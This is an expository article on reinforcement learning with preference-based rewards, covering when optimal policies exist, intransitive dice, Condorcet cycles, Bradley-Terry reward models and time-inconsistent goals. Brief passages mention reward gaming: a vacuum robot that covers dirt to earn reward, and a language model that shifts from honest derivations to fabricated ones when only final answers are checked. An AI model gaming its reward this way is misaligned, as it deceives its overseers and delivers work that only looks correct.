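# Cyclic and ill-posed optimal policies under preference-based rewards in reinforcement learning

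## When does a reinforcement learning problem have a best policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns how to act by trial and error. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a loop: the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Given this goal, it makes sense to ask for the best way to behave, and every finite problem has one.

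It is harder to say whether a best policy exists when the goal comes from comparisons, such as people choosing which of two chatbot answers they prefer. These comparisons may not be consistent with any single numerical score. Policy A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, and then it is unclear what "the best" means. Some goals have no best policy even though their comparisons never form a cycle. Others have a best policy that changes when an irrelevant detail does.

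### States, policies and total reward

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation, possibly at random. A trajectory is the full record of states and actions in one run. Because the environment and sometimes the policy involve chance, a policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories.

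Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses an example with a start state, a good state and a bad state. At the start, the agent has two actions, which we can call left and right. Left leads to the good state with probability p and right leads there with probability 1 − p; otherwise, the agent goes to the bad state. Every action in the good or bad state returns the agent to the start. Leaving the good state gives a reward of 1, and all other transitions give 0.

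This agent keeps collecting reward forever, so a plain sum could be infinite. The common remedy is to multiply a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total. Rewards come at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so a policy that reaches the good state with probability q on each round has value q(γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = qγ/(1 − γ²) from the start. With p = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, always going left has a value of 3.79, always going right 0.95, and tossing a coin each time 2.37.

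*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) also describes two other ways to add up rewards. One is the total over a fixed number of steps, where the best action may depend on how many steps remain. The other is the long-run average per step.

### Why a scalar reward guarantees a best policy

A reward of this kind is a scalar reward, which assigns a single number to each step and also to each policy. Ranking policies by these numbers cannot produce a cycle. If left beats the coin and the coin beats right, then left beats right.

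A best policy also exists, at least among deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Such a policy assigns one action to each state. With three states and two actions, there are eight of these policies, each with a numerical value, so at least one has the highest value.

Grand-Clément's proof shows why no policy with memory or random choices can do better than every table. The proof starts by giving each state a provisional value. An update then computes, for each action in a state, the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected provisional value of the next state, and the largest of these sums becomes the state's new value. Because the next state's value is multiplied by γ, each update shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of provisional values to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore lead to the same set of values from any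 starting point, and a further update leaves that set unchanged. In the example, these values are 3.79 for the start, 4.41 for the good state and 3.41 for the bad one.

Suppose the agent takes, in every state, an action that attains the maximum. This policy earns exactly those final values. Now suppose the agent instead follows any other policy, which may use memory and randomness, for one step and then receives the final value of the state it reaches. Its expected return is an average over actions, so it cannot exceed the largest term, which is the final value of the starting state. The same bound holds after any number of steps. As the number of steps t grows, γ^t shrinks the contribution of the value received on stopping to zero. Only the other policy's own reward remains, and it is no larger than the value of the first policy. The argument works from every state, so a single deterministic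 policy is best wherever the agent starts.

Grand-Clément also notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change the best policies. A best policy may not exist, however, when there are infinitely many actions. For example, if an agent can name any positive whole number n and receives a reward of 1 − 1/n, it has no best action, because n + 1 always gives a slightly higher reward.

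### From rewards to comparisons

The guarantee depends on someone being able to write down the reward. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns reward once its camera shows no dirt, and which may therefore cover the dirt up. It also mentions cancer treatment, where a patient's death ought to count as infinitely bad. Standard algorithms break on an infinite reward, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite number. Comparisons avoid this because a person only says which of two trajectories is better.

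Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, express a goal as a preference relation between probability distributions over trajectories. For two distributions A and B, the relation records whether B is at least as desirable as A. B is strictly preferred if it is at least as desirable as A but A is not at least as desirable as B. If each is at least as desirable as the other, they are equivalent. The relation compares distributions because each policy produces a distribution over trajectories. A policy is optimal if, from every history the agent can reach, its distribution is at least as desirable as that of every other policy. This definition does not assign numerical values to outcomes, and it does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists.

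A preference relation leaves out how firm a preference is. A preference function includes this by giving the probability P(x, y) that a judge prefers x to y, where a tie counts as one half each way and P(x, y) + P(y, x) = 1. Here, the preference margin of x over y is P(x, y) − P(y, x). If a judge picks x over y seven times in ten, the margin of x over y is 0.4 and that of y over x is −0.4. (*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) subtracts one half from P instead, which halves the margin and keeps its sign.) One policy beats another if the margin of its trajectory over the other's is positive on average, when one trajectory is drawn from each policy.

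In a preference cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Preferences that contain a cycle are intransitive. Three dice can be numbered so that they form a cycle, with each die beating one of the others more than half the time.

Scalar rewards fit into this scheme as a special case, in which the margin of x over y is the difference r(x) − r(y). Margins of that form add up along a chain. If A beats B by 3 and B beats C by 2, then A beats C by 5, and C's margin over A is −5. Go once round any loop and the margins sum to zero. In a cycle all three are positive and cannot sum to zero, so no reward difference can reproduce them. Every scalar reward therefore gives a preference margin, while some preference margins come from no scalar reward at all. (John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s exactly which preference relations an expected reward can express.)

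### How human feedback becomes a reward

Much of the work on learning from human comparisons nevertheless turns them back into a scalar reward. The tool for this is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the canonical basis for a reward model. Each item has a hidden strength, and people's choices are noisy readings of it. If we write the strength of x as e^r(x), the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers x to y as

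e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)).

The probability that x beats y depends only on the gap r(x) − r(y). It is 50 per cent for a gap of 0, 73 per cent for a gap of 1, and 88 per cent for a gap of 2. The model therefore predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If x beats y 73 per cent of the time and y beats z 73 per cent of the time, then x must beat z 88 per cent of the time. A preference cycle would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which no three numbers satisfy.

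In the standard pipeline for language models, engineers first fine-tune a model on example answers to get a reference policy. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer a person chose, and train a second model to score each answer. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to the person's choice. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that training in effect adjusts the scores until the predicted win rates match the observed ones. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss. Outside language, the items compared are often short stretches of a trajectory. *RENEW* (2026) describes a label of one half for pairs that a person likes equally.

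The last stage is ordinary reinforcement learning on the fitted score, with an added penalty. The policy maximises its expected score minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy. The divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference policy's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

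At this last stage the goal is a scalar reward again, and a best policy exists whatever the comparisons looked like. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies a limitation of the method: it can represent only transitive preferences. If people's preferences are cyclic, the fitted reward will still have a best policy, even though the preferences themselves may not.

### What "well posed" means for a policy

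In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes continuously with the data. Requiring a unique optimal policy is too strict, because a problem can have several equally good policies without being defective. In the three-state example, setting p to one half makes left and right equally good, so every policy has the same value, 2.37, and is optimal.

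Optimisation theory has definitions of well-posedness that allow for several equally good solutions, and *Exact penalty functions and global saddle points of augmented Lagrangians* (2025) uses some of them. Roughly, they require candidates whose values approach the optimum to come arbitrarily close to some solution, no matter which.

A tie among three policies is quite unlike a cycle among them. After a tie, a designer can pick any of the three and have no cause for regret. In a cycle, whichever of the three the designer picks, another is strictly preferred to it. (Whether a random mixture of the three could serve as the answer is a separate matter.)

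Stability is harder to guarantee, because a best policy can change abruptly even when its value barely changes. Xu (2025) states in *The Policy Cliff* that if no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε when γ = 0.9. No such bound holds for the policy. In the earlier tie at p = 0.5, giving the agent a bonus of 0.001 whenever it goes left from the start makes going left the only optimal choice. Moving the bonus to the other action flips the optimal choice. This jump does no harm, though, because an agent that makes the wrong choice loses only about 0.005 out of 2.37.

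Xu is much more worried about such jumps in language models, with some reason. Suppose the reward checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem. An honest derivation and a fabricated one then receive the same reward, and a tiny change in the reward can switch the model from honesty to fabrication. The problem seems to be less the tie than the reward, which omits something the designer cares about. A tie is harmless only if the reward covers everything that matters. Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for randomness, makes the policy change smoothly with the reward, though it makes behaviour more random.

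An objective is ill-posed if it has no best policy or if its best policy changes with details that should not matter. Harmless ties between best policies do not make an objective ill-posed.

### Three things called "cycling"

A preference cycle is a property of the goal, so it exists whether or not anyone trains an agent.

A training algorithm can also cycle between policies. In their 2026 paper, Colaço Carr and colleagues train policies with the Hedge rule, which shifts probability towards actions that do well against the current policy. Under this rule, the last iterate, the policy at the end of training, does not converge. They therefore build their final policy from the average iterate, the average of all policies during training, and prove that it approaches an optimal policy. Unsettled training is weak evidence of a preference cycle, since an algorithm that takes overly large steps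 can oscillate even with an ordinary scalar reward.

The problem in the three-state example has a best policy, even though its agent moves in circles, returning to the start every second step for as long as it runs.

Circular preferences and circular motion occur together in one of that 2026 paper's tasks, which uses Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The preference margin gives 70 per cent of its weight to the arm being further counter-clockwise and 30 per cent to the fingertip being further from the centre. At equal reach, a position slightly further counter-clockwise is always preferred, so the preferences over positions form a cycle. The optimal policy, in the sense that no other policy beats it on average, sweeps the fingertip in a circle. An ordinary scalar reward for turning counter-clockwise could produce much the same sweep, so an observer could not tell from the motion which kind of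 objective was used.

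## How do reasonable preferences produce a cycle among policies?

An agent can rank outcomes from worst to best and still have cyclic preferences among its policies. The standard example is a game with three unusual dice. Two players each choose a die and roll it, and the higher number wins. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues) turns this game into a small reinforcement learning problem.

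### Three dice that beat one another

| Die | Numbers and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| A | 1 (1/6) or 4 (5/6) |
| B | 3 (5/6) or 6 (1/6) |
| C | 2 (1/2) or 5 (1/2) |

No number appears on more than one die, so two different dice never tie. A beats B only if A shows 4 and B shows 3, which happens with probability 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36. B wins the other 11/36 of the time. The preference margin of A over B is therefore 25/36 − 11/36 = 14/36.

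B beats C whenever B shows 6, which has probability 1/6. B also wins when it shows 3 and C shows 2, which has probability 5/12. B therefore wins with probability 7/12, or 21/36, and its margin over C is 6/36.

C beats A whenever C shows 5, which has probability 1/2. It also wins when C shows 2 and A shows 1, which has probability 1/12. The total probability is again 7/12, so the margin of C over A is also 6/36.

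So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The margins around this loop sum to 26/36, but margins that come from a scalar reward sum to zero around any loop.

In the reinforcement learning version, the agent starts in a state where it can either throw A or move to a second state, where it must throw B or C. A run ends in one of six final states, one for each number. Each deterministic policy amounts to throwing one particular die. The agent ranks the final states in order from 6, the best, down to 1, the worst. The cycle appears only when the agent compares policies, each of which is a gamble over those states.

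### Counting wins

The cycle arises when policies are compared by probabilistic dominance. Under this rule, if two policies are each run once, independently, the better policy is the one more likely to produce the preferred run. An agent can estimate which one that is by running each policy many times and comparing every run of one with every run of the other.

The rule is attractive because it needs only the order of the outcomes, not how much better a 6 is than a 5. Repainting B's 6 as 600 would raise B's average roll sharply, but it wouldn't change the winner of any game or any of the three margins.

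Gilbert and colleagues also give the more practical example of a racing driver, who prefers any finish to going off the track and an earlier finish to a later one. An ordinary reward needs a penalty for going off, and the size of that penalty matters a great deal. In their simulation, raising it from 10 to 40 reduced how often an agent that maximised expected reward went off, from 48 to 26 per cent of races, but increased its average finishing time from 4.34 to 9.09. An agent trained on probabilistic dominance needed no penalty. It beat the most cautious of the other agents in 54 per cent of races and lost 34 per cent, but was about even with the boldest, winning 37 per cent and losing 36.

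The same paper gives a general formula for comparing policies. Write φ(x, y) for the margin of outcome x over outcome y, and p(x) and q(y) for the probabilities that the two policies reach those outcomes. The margin of the first policy over the second is then

φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of outcomes. For probabilistic dominance, φ(x, y) is 1 if x is better, −1 if y is better and 0 if they are equal. Other familiar rules fit the formula too. Setting φ(x, y) = x − y compares average rolls, and another choice of φ compares the chances of reaching some target. Neither of those rules can produce a cycle, because each gives every policy a single number. They need not agree on a winner, though. With a target of 4 the best die is A, with a target of 5 it is C, and with a target of 6 it is B.

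Probabilistic dominance does not account for how much a policy wins by. Across the 36 equally likely pairs of rolls, A beats B 25 times, each by one point. B wins only 11 times, but ten of those wins are by two points and one is by five, so they also total 25 points. All three dice average 3.5, so an agent whose reward was the number it rolled would have no reason to prefer one over another.

Every win counts as 1, so 6 over 5, 5 over 4 and 6 over 4 all have a margin of 1. If these margins were differences in reward, the first two would add up to the third. The six numbers still have a clear order when single rolls are compared, but the mismatch matters once the agent averages over random rolls, because the average depends on the sizes of the margins as well as their signs.

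A stricter rule, stochastic dominance, never produces cycles. It ranks one policy above another only if, for every outcome, the first is at least as likely to do that well or better, and more likely for at least one outcome. A reaches 4 or more far more often than B does, but B can reach 6 and A cannot, so neither dominates. The other two pairs are also unranked, so the rule avoids the cycle here but gives the agent no guidance in choosing among the three policies.

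### Why working backwards fails

A standard way to solve a problem with several decisions is to work backward from the last one. In the second state of the dice problem, the agent chooses B over C because B beats C. At the start, it therefore compares throwing A with moving on to throw B, and it throws A because A beats B. But C beats A, and the agent could have moved on and thrown C.

Suppose the agent first chooses between throwing B and moving on to a state that offers A and C. In that state it would choose C, because C beats A. But B beats C, so the agent throws B at the start. If the first choice is instead between throwing C and moving on to A and B, the agent throws C. The agent always throws whichever die is offered by itself at the start, even though the dice and the preferences stay the same, so the objective is ill-posed.

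Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, note that working backwards is not valid in general for preferences of this kind. They also prove that finding the best deterministic plan in a decision tree is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. (Random plans are another matter, and Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, in *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions*, had already looked for the best policy among them.)

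An agent with cyclic preferences is also easy to exploit. If it holds die B, it should be willing to pay a penny to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. It then has the die it started with and three fewer pennies.

### Consistent people, inconsistent group

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, found the same pattern in elections. Suppose three voters rank three candidates as follows.

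| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer candidate X to Y, voters 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer Z to X, so each candidate loses to another by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, which *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (2018) mentions as an example of how combining people's preferences often makes them intransitive.

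Each voter's ranking is clear and reasonable, and a scalar reward could easily represent it, but no scalar reward fits the majority's choices. The same problem can arise when engineers pool comparisons from many people to train one agent. If each comparison went to one of these three voters at random, X would beat Y, Y would beat Z, and Z would beat X, each with probability 2/3, a margin of 1/3. The pooled data would look as if they came from one judge with noisy, cyclic preferences.

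The dice are a case of Condorcet's paradox with random throws in place of voters. Each throw of all three dice ranks them by the numbers they show, just as a ballot ranks candidates. If A and B each have six faces and C has two equally likely sides, there are 72 equally likely throws.

| Order of the dice, highest first | Throws out of 72 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 25 |
| C, A, B | 25 |
| B, C, A | 12 |
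| B, A, C | 5 |
| C, B, A | 5 |

As before, A is ahead of B in 50 throws, B is ahead of C in 42, and C is ahead of A in 42. Each throw gives a consistent order, and the cycle comes from taking a majority for each pair separately.

Weng (2017) points out this connection between probabilistic dominance and voting in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*. The connection is why reinforcement learning researchers use the term Condorcet winner for an option that beats every other in pairwise comparison. The three dice have no Condorcet winner.

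### Better on two features out of three

One person's preferences can form a cycle even without randomness. Suppose someone compares possible partners on intelligence, looks and wealth, and prefers whoever is better on at least two of the three.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | high | low | medium |
| Q | medium | high | low |
| R | low | medium | high |

P beats Q on intelligence and wealth, Q beats R on intelligence and looks, and R beats P on looks and wealth. The features now take the place of the voters, and the rule again counts wins but ignores their size. If the person instead gave two points for high, one for medium and none for low, all three candidates would score 3.

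The cycle depends on the medium grades. If each candidate had two of the qualities and lacked the third, any two candidates would share one quality and each have one that the other lacked, so every pair would tie under the rule.

May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that preferences based on many criteria should be expected to form cycles. *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* reports that participants in May's experiment compared possible partners who each fell short on one of these three qualities, and that a significant portion of participants gave the same cycle. May concluded that utility, the economist's version of a scalar reward, could not even approximately represent people's preferences in many economic situations.

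That conclusion goes far beyond the experiment. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, listed May's study among several that found no significant violation of transitivity, at least in the sense that applies to repeated choices. Still, the rule produces cycles whether or not people often use it. A designer who compared a robot's routes by duration, energy use and length, and chose the route that was better on two of the three, could easily get a cycle.

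Here, unlike with the dice, the outcomes themselves form a cycle. Policies that each lead to one of these outcomes always, or nearly always, therefore form a cycle too. In one of Gilbert and colleagues' experiments, an agent starts with cyclic preferences among three corners of a nine-square grid and crosses the grid to one of them, with a 20 per cent chance of a wrong turn at each step.

### Ignoring small differences

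Tversky describes another way a cycle can arise, in which the criteria are not equally important. An employer cares much more about intelligence than experience, but knows that intelligence tests are not perfectly reliable. The employer therefore prefers the applicant with the higher IQ score if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and the more experienced applicant otherwise. The numbers below follow the pattern of Tversky's example.

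| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| K | 120 | 6 |
| L | 123 | 4 |
| M | 126 | 2 |

K and L are only 3 points apart, so the employer prefers K, who has more experience. For the same reason, the employer prefers L to M. But M is 6 points ahead of K, which is too much to ignore, so the employer prefers M to K.

Each of these choices seems sensible, but two differences in IQ that are each too small to count add up to one that does count. A fixed rate of exchange between the criteria would prevent the cycle. If two extra years of experience outweigh 3 points of IQ, then four extra years outweigh 6 points, and K should beat M. The employer has good reason not to set such a rate, since a small gap in test scores may be noise. But without one, there may be no way to give each candidate a single score that matches the choices.

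Tversky designed an experiment to bring out this behaviour. It used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differed by 25 cents in payoff and 1/24 in probability. Participants saw the payoff as a number but the probability as a sector of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge.

One student chose the gamble with the higher payoff in 75 to 85 per cent of the trials for each pair of neighbouring gambles, but chose the lower-paying $4.00 gamble 85 per cent of the time when comparing the two ends of the series. Another participant explained that neighbouring gambles differed little, so he or she chose by payoff, but paid attention to probability when the difference in it was big. When asked, this participant did not think that choosing this way could lead to intransitive choices.

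Tversky had selected these students because they showed signs of the pattern in an earlier session, so their choices are evidence that such cycles can occur but not that they are common. The results from 36 other students give better evidence about the cause. Thirteen of them showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the gaps in probability were twice as large, as one would expect if people ignore only small differences.

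Instructions for judging an agent can easily contain the same rule, such as "Prefer the safer run, but if there is hardly any difference in safety, prefer the faster one." This rule produces a cycle in a long enough series of runs, each slightly faster and slightly less safe than the one before. A judge following it prefers each run to the previous one because it is faster, but prefers the first run to the last because it is noticeably safer.

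### The first response: assume there are no cycles

Researchers encountered this problem soon after they began developing reinforcement learning without numerical rewards. In 2012, Johannes Fürnkranz and others proposed an algorithm that learns from comparisons between trajectories. Buffet and colleagues connect the algorithm with probabilistic dominance and say that, under that rule, cycles leave the optimal solution poorly defined.

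Two years later, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues addressed this difficulty in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their evolutionary method generates a batch of candidate policies, keeps the best few and uses them to produce the next batch. Choosing the best few requires a ranking, and they recognised that probabilistic dominance may not supply one. If the candidates were the three dice and only one could be kept, the comparisons would give no reason to prefer any of them. They therefore ranked candidates by how many others each one beats, although this still leaves the three dice tied.

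They also looked for conditions under which some deterministic policy is unbeaten. One condition, which they call "quite strong", requires that for any two policies, one never has a higher chance than the other of moving from any given state into any given set of states. Taken literally, this is too strong to be useful. A policy with a lower chance of entering one set of states must have a higher chance of entering the rest, so the condition can hold only if all policies move between states with exactly the same probabilities, in which case no policy is better than another.

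Others assumed that cycles do not occur. Weng traces this approach to the paper that introduced dueling bandits, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. One mild assumption of this sort, which Tversky calls weak stochastic transitivity, is that if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x beats z at least half the time. The dice violate this assumption, because A beats B in 25/36 of games and B beats C in 21/36, but A beats C in only 15/36.

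Transitivity makes learning much easier, because an agent looking for the best option can discard any option that has clearly lost to another. With the dice, discarding losers fails in the same way as working backwards. The last die to enter the comparison always wins, whichever die that is. If the agent compares A with B, keeps A and then compares it with C, it ends up with C. If it begins with B and C, it ends up with A.

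Weng describes two later responses that don't require the assumption. One uses a voting rule to choose among the options in a cycle, and the other lets the agent choose its policy at random.

The assumption is safer for outcomes than for policies. A designer can often check that the outcomes have a sensible order, but the dice example shows that policies can still form a cycle when they do. Checking the policies directly is rarely practical because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With two actions in each of 20 states, there are more than a million.

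## Can there be no best policy even when preferences do not cycle?

Preferences can rank every policy without a cycle and still put no policy at the top. Suppose a tax office audits each return with probability p. Audits cost money, so the office wants p to be low, but if it never audits anyone, everybody cheats. Let a policy be worth 1 − p when p is positive and −1 when p is zero.

Auditing one return in ten has a value of 0.9, and auditing one in a hundred has a value of 0.99. Whatever positive audit rate p the office picks, p/2 would be better. The values get arbitrarily close to 1, but no policy reaches 1, and the limiting policy, p = 0, is the worst of all.

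Every policy here has a number, so the ranking is complete and has no cycles, but the number is not an expected reward. If auditing and not auditing each had a fixed reward, the value of a policy would be a weighted average of the two. It would change in a straight line as p went from 0 to 1, so it would be highest at one of the ends, and a best policy would exist. There is no best policy here because the number drops suddenly at p = 0.

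In practice the office could settle for p = 0.001 and lose almost nothing. But if a computer rounded 0.001 down to zero, the value would fall from 0.999 to −1.

### When a later situation calls for a different plan

In a problem with several steps, the plan that is best at the start can stop being the best partway through. Colaço Carr and colleagues build an example in their 2023 paper that amounts to a game with a coin and a button. The coin starts on heads. The agent presses the button or leaves it alone, someone tosses the coin, the agent chooses again, and a second toss ends the run.

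The goal depends on how many times the agent is expected to press. Fewer expected presses are better, unless the run is certain to begin with no press followed by heads, in which case more are better.

| Plan | Value at the start | Value after no press, then heads |
|---|---|---|
| Never press | 0 | 0 |
| Press only if the first toss gives heads | −1/2 | 1 |

At the start, no plan can make heads certain, so pressing is bad and "never press" is the best plan. But half the time the coin lands on heads, which puts the agent in the special case where pressing is worth 1 and not pressing is worth 0. An optimal policy, as defined earlier, has to be the best both at the start and after heads. No such policy exists here, because any policy that presses after heads is not the best at the start.

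So the result depends on a demanding definition of "best policy". If a policy only had to be best at the start, this game would have one.

The goal in this game is contrived, but a common goal in finance has the same defect. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. The agent wants a high average total with low variance. Suppose its score is the mean total minus three times the variance, and the first number is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Always adding 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Adding 1 only after a 0 always gives a total of 1, which scores 1 and is the best plan at the start. But once the agent has received a 1, no uncertainty remains, so it would do better to abandon the plan and add 1, for a total of 2 instead of 1.

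Discounting can cause the same problem. Suppose a reward t days away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its size. A reward of 15 in seven days is then worth 1.88 today and a reward of 10 in five days is worth 1.67, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. Five days later, the 10 is available immediately and the 15 is two days away and worth 5, so the agent takes the 10. With the usual discount factor γ, waiting two more days multiplies a reward's value by γ² however far away the reward is, so the agent keeps to its plan. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that this exponential form keeps plans consistent over time, and that other forms generally don't.

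Economists have studied such conflicts for decades and distinguish three ways to behave. An agent can commit to the plan that looked best at the start. It can fail to notice the problem and do whatever looks best at each moment, which *Who Are I* (2021) calls naive. Or it can predict what it will do later and choose its best action now given that prediction. The last approach, which goes back to Robert Strotz, treats the agent's later selves as players in a game and looks for an equilibrium, a plan that none of them wants to abandon.

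In the payment example, the agent that commits scores 1. The other two always add 1 and score 0.75, behaving alike because there is only one decision to make. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) argues that an equilibrium is often preferable anyway, since the committed plan is optimal only when judged from the first moment. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) proves that an equilibrium exists for a broad class of discounting rules, but concedes that it isn't always clear the agent should play it. An equilibrium is a compromise between conflicting goals, and a designer who wants a score of 1 has little reason to accept 0.75.

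### The four conditions behind a scalar reward

Knowing exactly which goals a scalar reward can express helps identify which goals are safe from these problems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern characterized these expressible goals with four conditions on preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A policy is a lottery over trajectories.

| Condition | What it requires |
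|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A with C is at least as good as the same mixture of B with C. |
| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. |

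Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with an example in which you prefer an apple to a banana and are offered a choice of two equally weighted coins. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. You should choose the apple coin, whatever that weighting is, because the chocolate is the same for both. Continuity requires that if you like apples most and chocolate least, some weighting makes you indifferent between a banana for certain and a coin toss for an apple or chocolate.

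By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a numerical reward whose expected total ranks lotteries in the same order as the preferences do.

Continuity lets us give each outcome a number. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Every other outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its number is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. If a banana is as good as a 70 per cent chance of an apple and a 30 per cent chance of chocolate, the banana gets 0.7. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble. This turns the lottery into a single gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the lottery's expected value.

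The values are unique except for their zero point and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Only the total for each trajectory is fixed, so a designer can still divide it among the steps in different ways, as in reward shaping.

A preference cycle violates transitivity. Bowling and colleagues defend transitivity in only one sentence, writing that "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences". Transitivity is a reasonable requirement for one person's considered goal, but much less obviously reasonable for pooled feedback, because three voters who each have coherent goals can together produce a cycle.

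### What a best policy needs

A best policy can exist under weaker conditions than a scalar reward requires. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that a problem with a fixed number of steps and finitely many actions and observations has a deterministic best policy if preferences are complete, transitive and consistent. Consistency means that if lottery B is at least as good as lottery A, and both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions, the mixture with B is at least as good as the mixture with A.

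Consistency is weaker than independence. When two options are each mixed with the same third option, consistency allows a strict preference between them to become a tie but not to reverse, while independence rules out both.

The proof works backwards from the last action. For every history that could precede it, the agent chooses among finitely many actions, each of which yields a lottery. A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many lotteries has at least one top-ranked lottery, so the agent picks an action that yields one.

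One step earlier, each action leads by chance to one of several histories, and the plan already contains a best continuation for each. If another policy continues differently, its continuations can be replaced with the plan's, one at a time. Each replacement swaps one component of a mixture for another that is at least as good and leaves the rest alone, so by consistency the mixture gets no worse. By transitivity, the policy that results from all the replacements is at least as good as the original. It differs from the plan only in its present action. If it chooses that action at random, it is a mixture of lotteries that are each no better than the one the best action gives, and the same argument shows that the mixture is no better either. The agent therefore takes the best action, and the argument repeats one step earlier until it reaches the start.

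By the same reasoning, if no single change of action improves a policy at any history, then no larger change improves it, so it is enough to check single changes.

Working backwards failed for the dice because the preferences among them were intransitive. In the tax office and the button game, the ranking is transitive but not consistent. The tax office prefers auditing everyone (worth 0) to auditing no one (worth −1). If each is mixed half and half with auditing everyone, the first stays at 0 but the second becomes p = 1/2, which is worth 0.5, so the order reverses. In the button game, when heads is certain, pressing after heads is better than not pressing, but it is worse when there is also a chance of tails. In the discounting example, the agent's ranking at each moment meets all three conditions, but working backwards still fails because the ranking changes over time and the theorem assumes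 a single ranking for the whole run.

These conditions are sufficient, but a best policy can exist without them. If the coin in the button game always lands on heads, the agent should leave the button alone the first time and press it the second time. That plan is best at every point, even though the preferences are as inconsistent as before. Whether inconsistent preferences rule out a best policy can therefore depend on the environment.

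### Goals that no scalar reward expresses

A best policy can exist without continuity or the second half of independence, so some goals have a best policy but no matching reward. One of the two examples from Colaço Carr and colleagues is a goal that ranks policies by one score and uses a second score only to break exact ties.

The three dice from earlier all average 3.5. Suppose the agent wants the highest average and breaks ties by the chance of rolling a 6. That chance is 1/6 for B and zero for A and C, so B is the best policy. Working backwards finds B regardless of the order in which the dice are offered, whereas the answer changed with the order when the agent compared dice by counting wins.

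No scalar reward expresses this goal, because the goal violates continuity. Rolling a 4 for certain is better than throwing B, which is better than throwing A. Continuity would require some mixture of A and the certain 4 to be exactly as good as B, but no such mixture exists. Any chance of the certain 4, however small, raises the mixture's average above 3.5 and makes it better than B. With no chance of the 4, the mixture is just A, which is worse than B.

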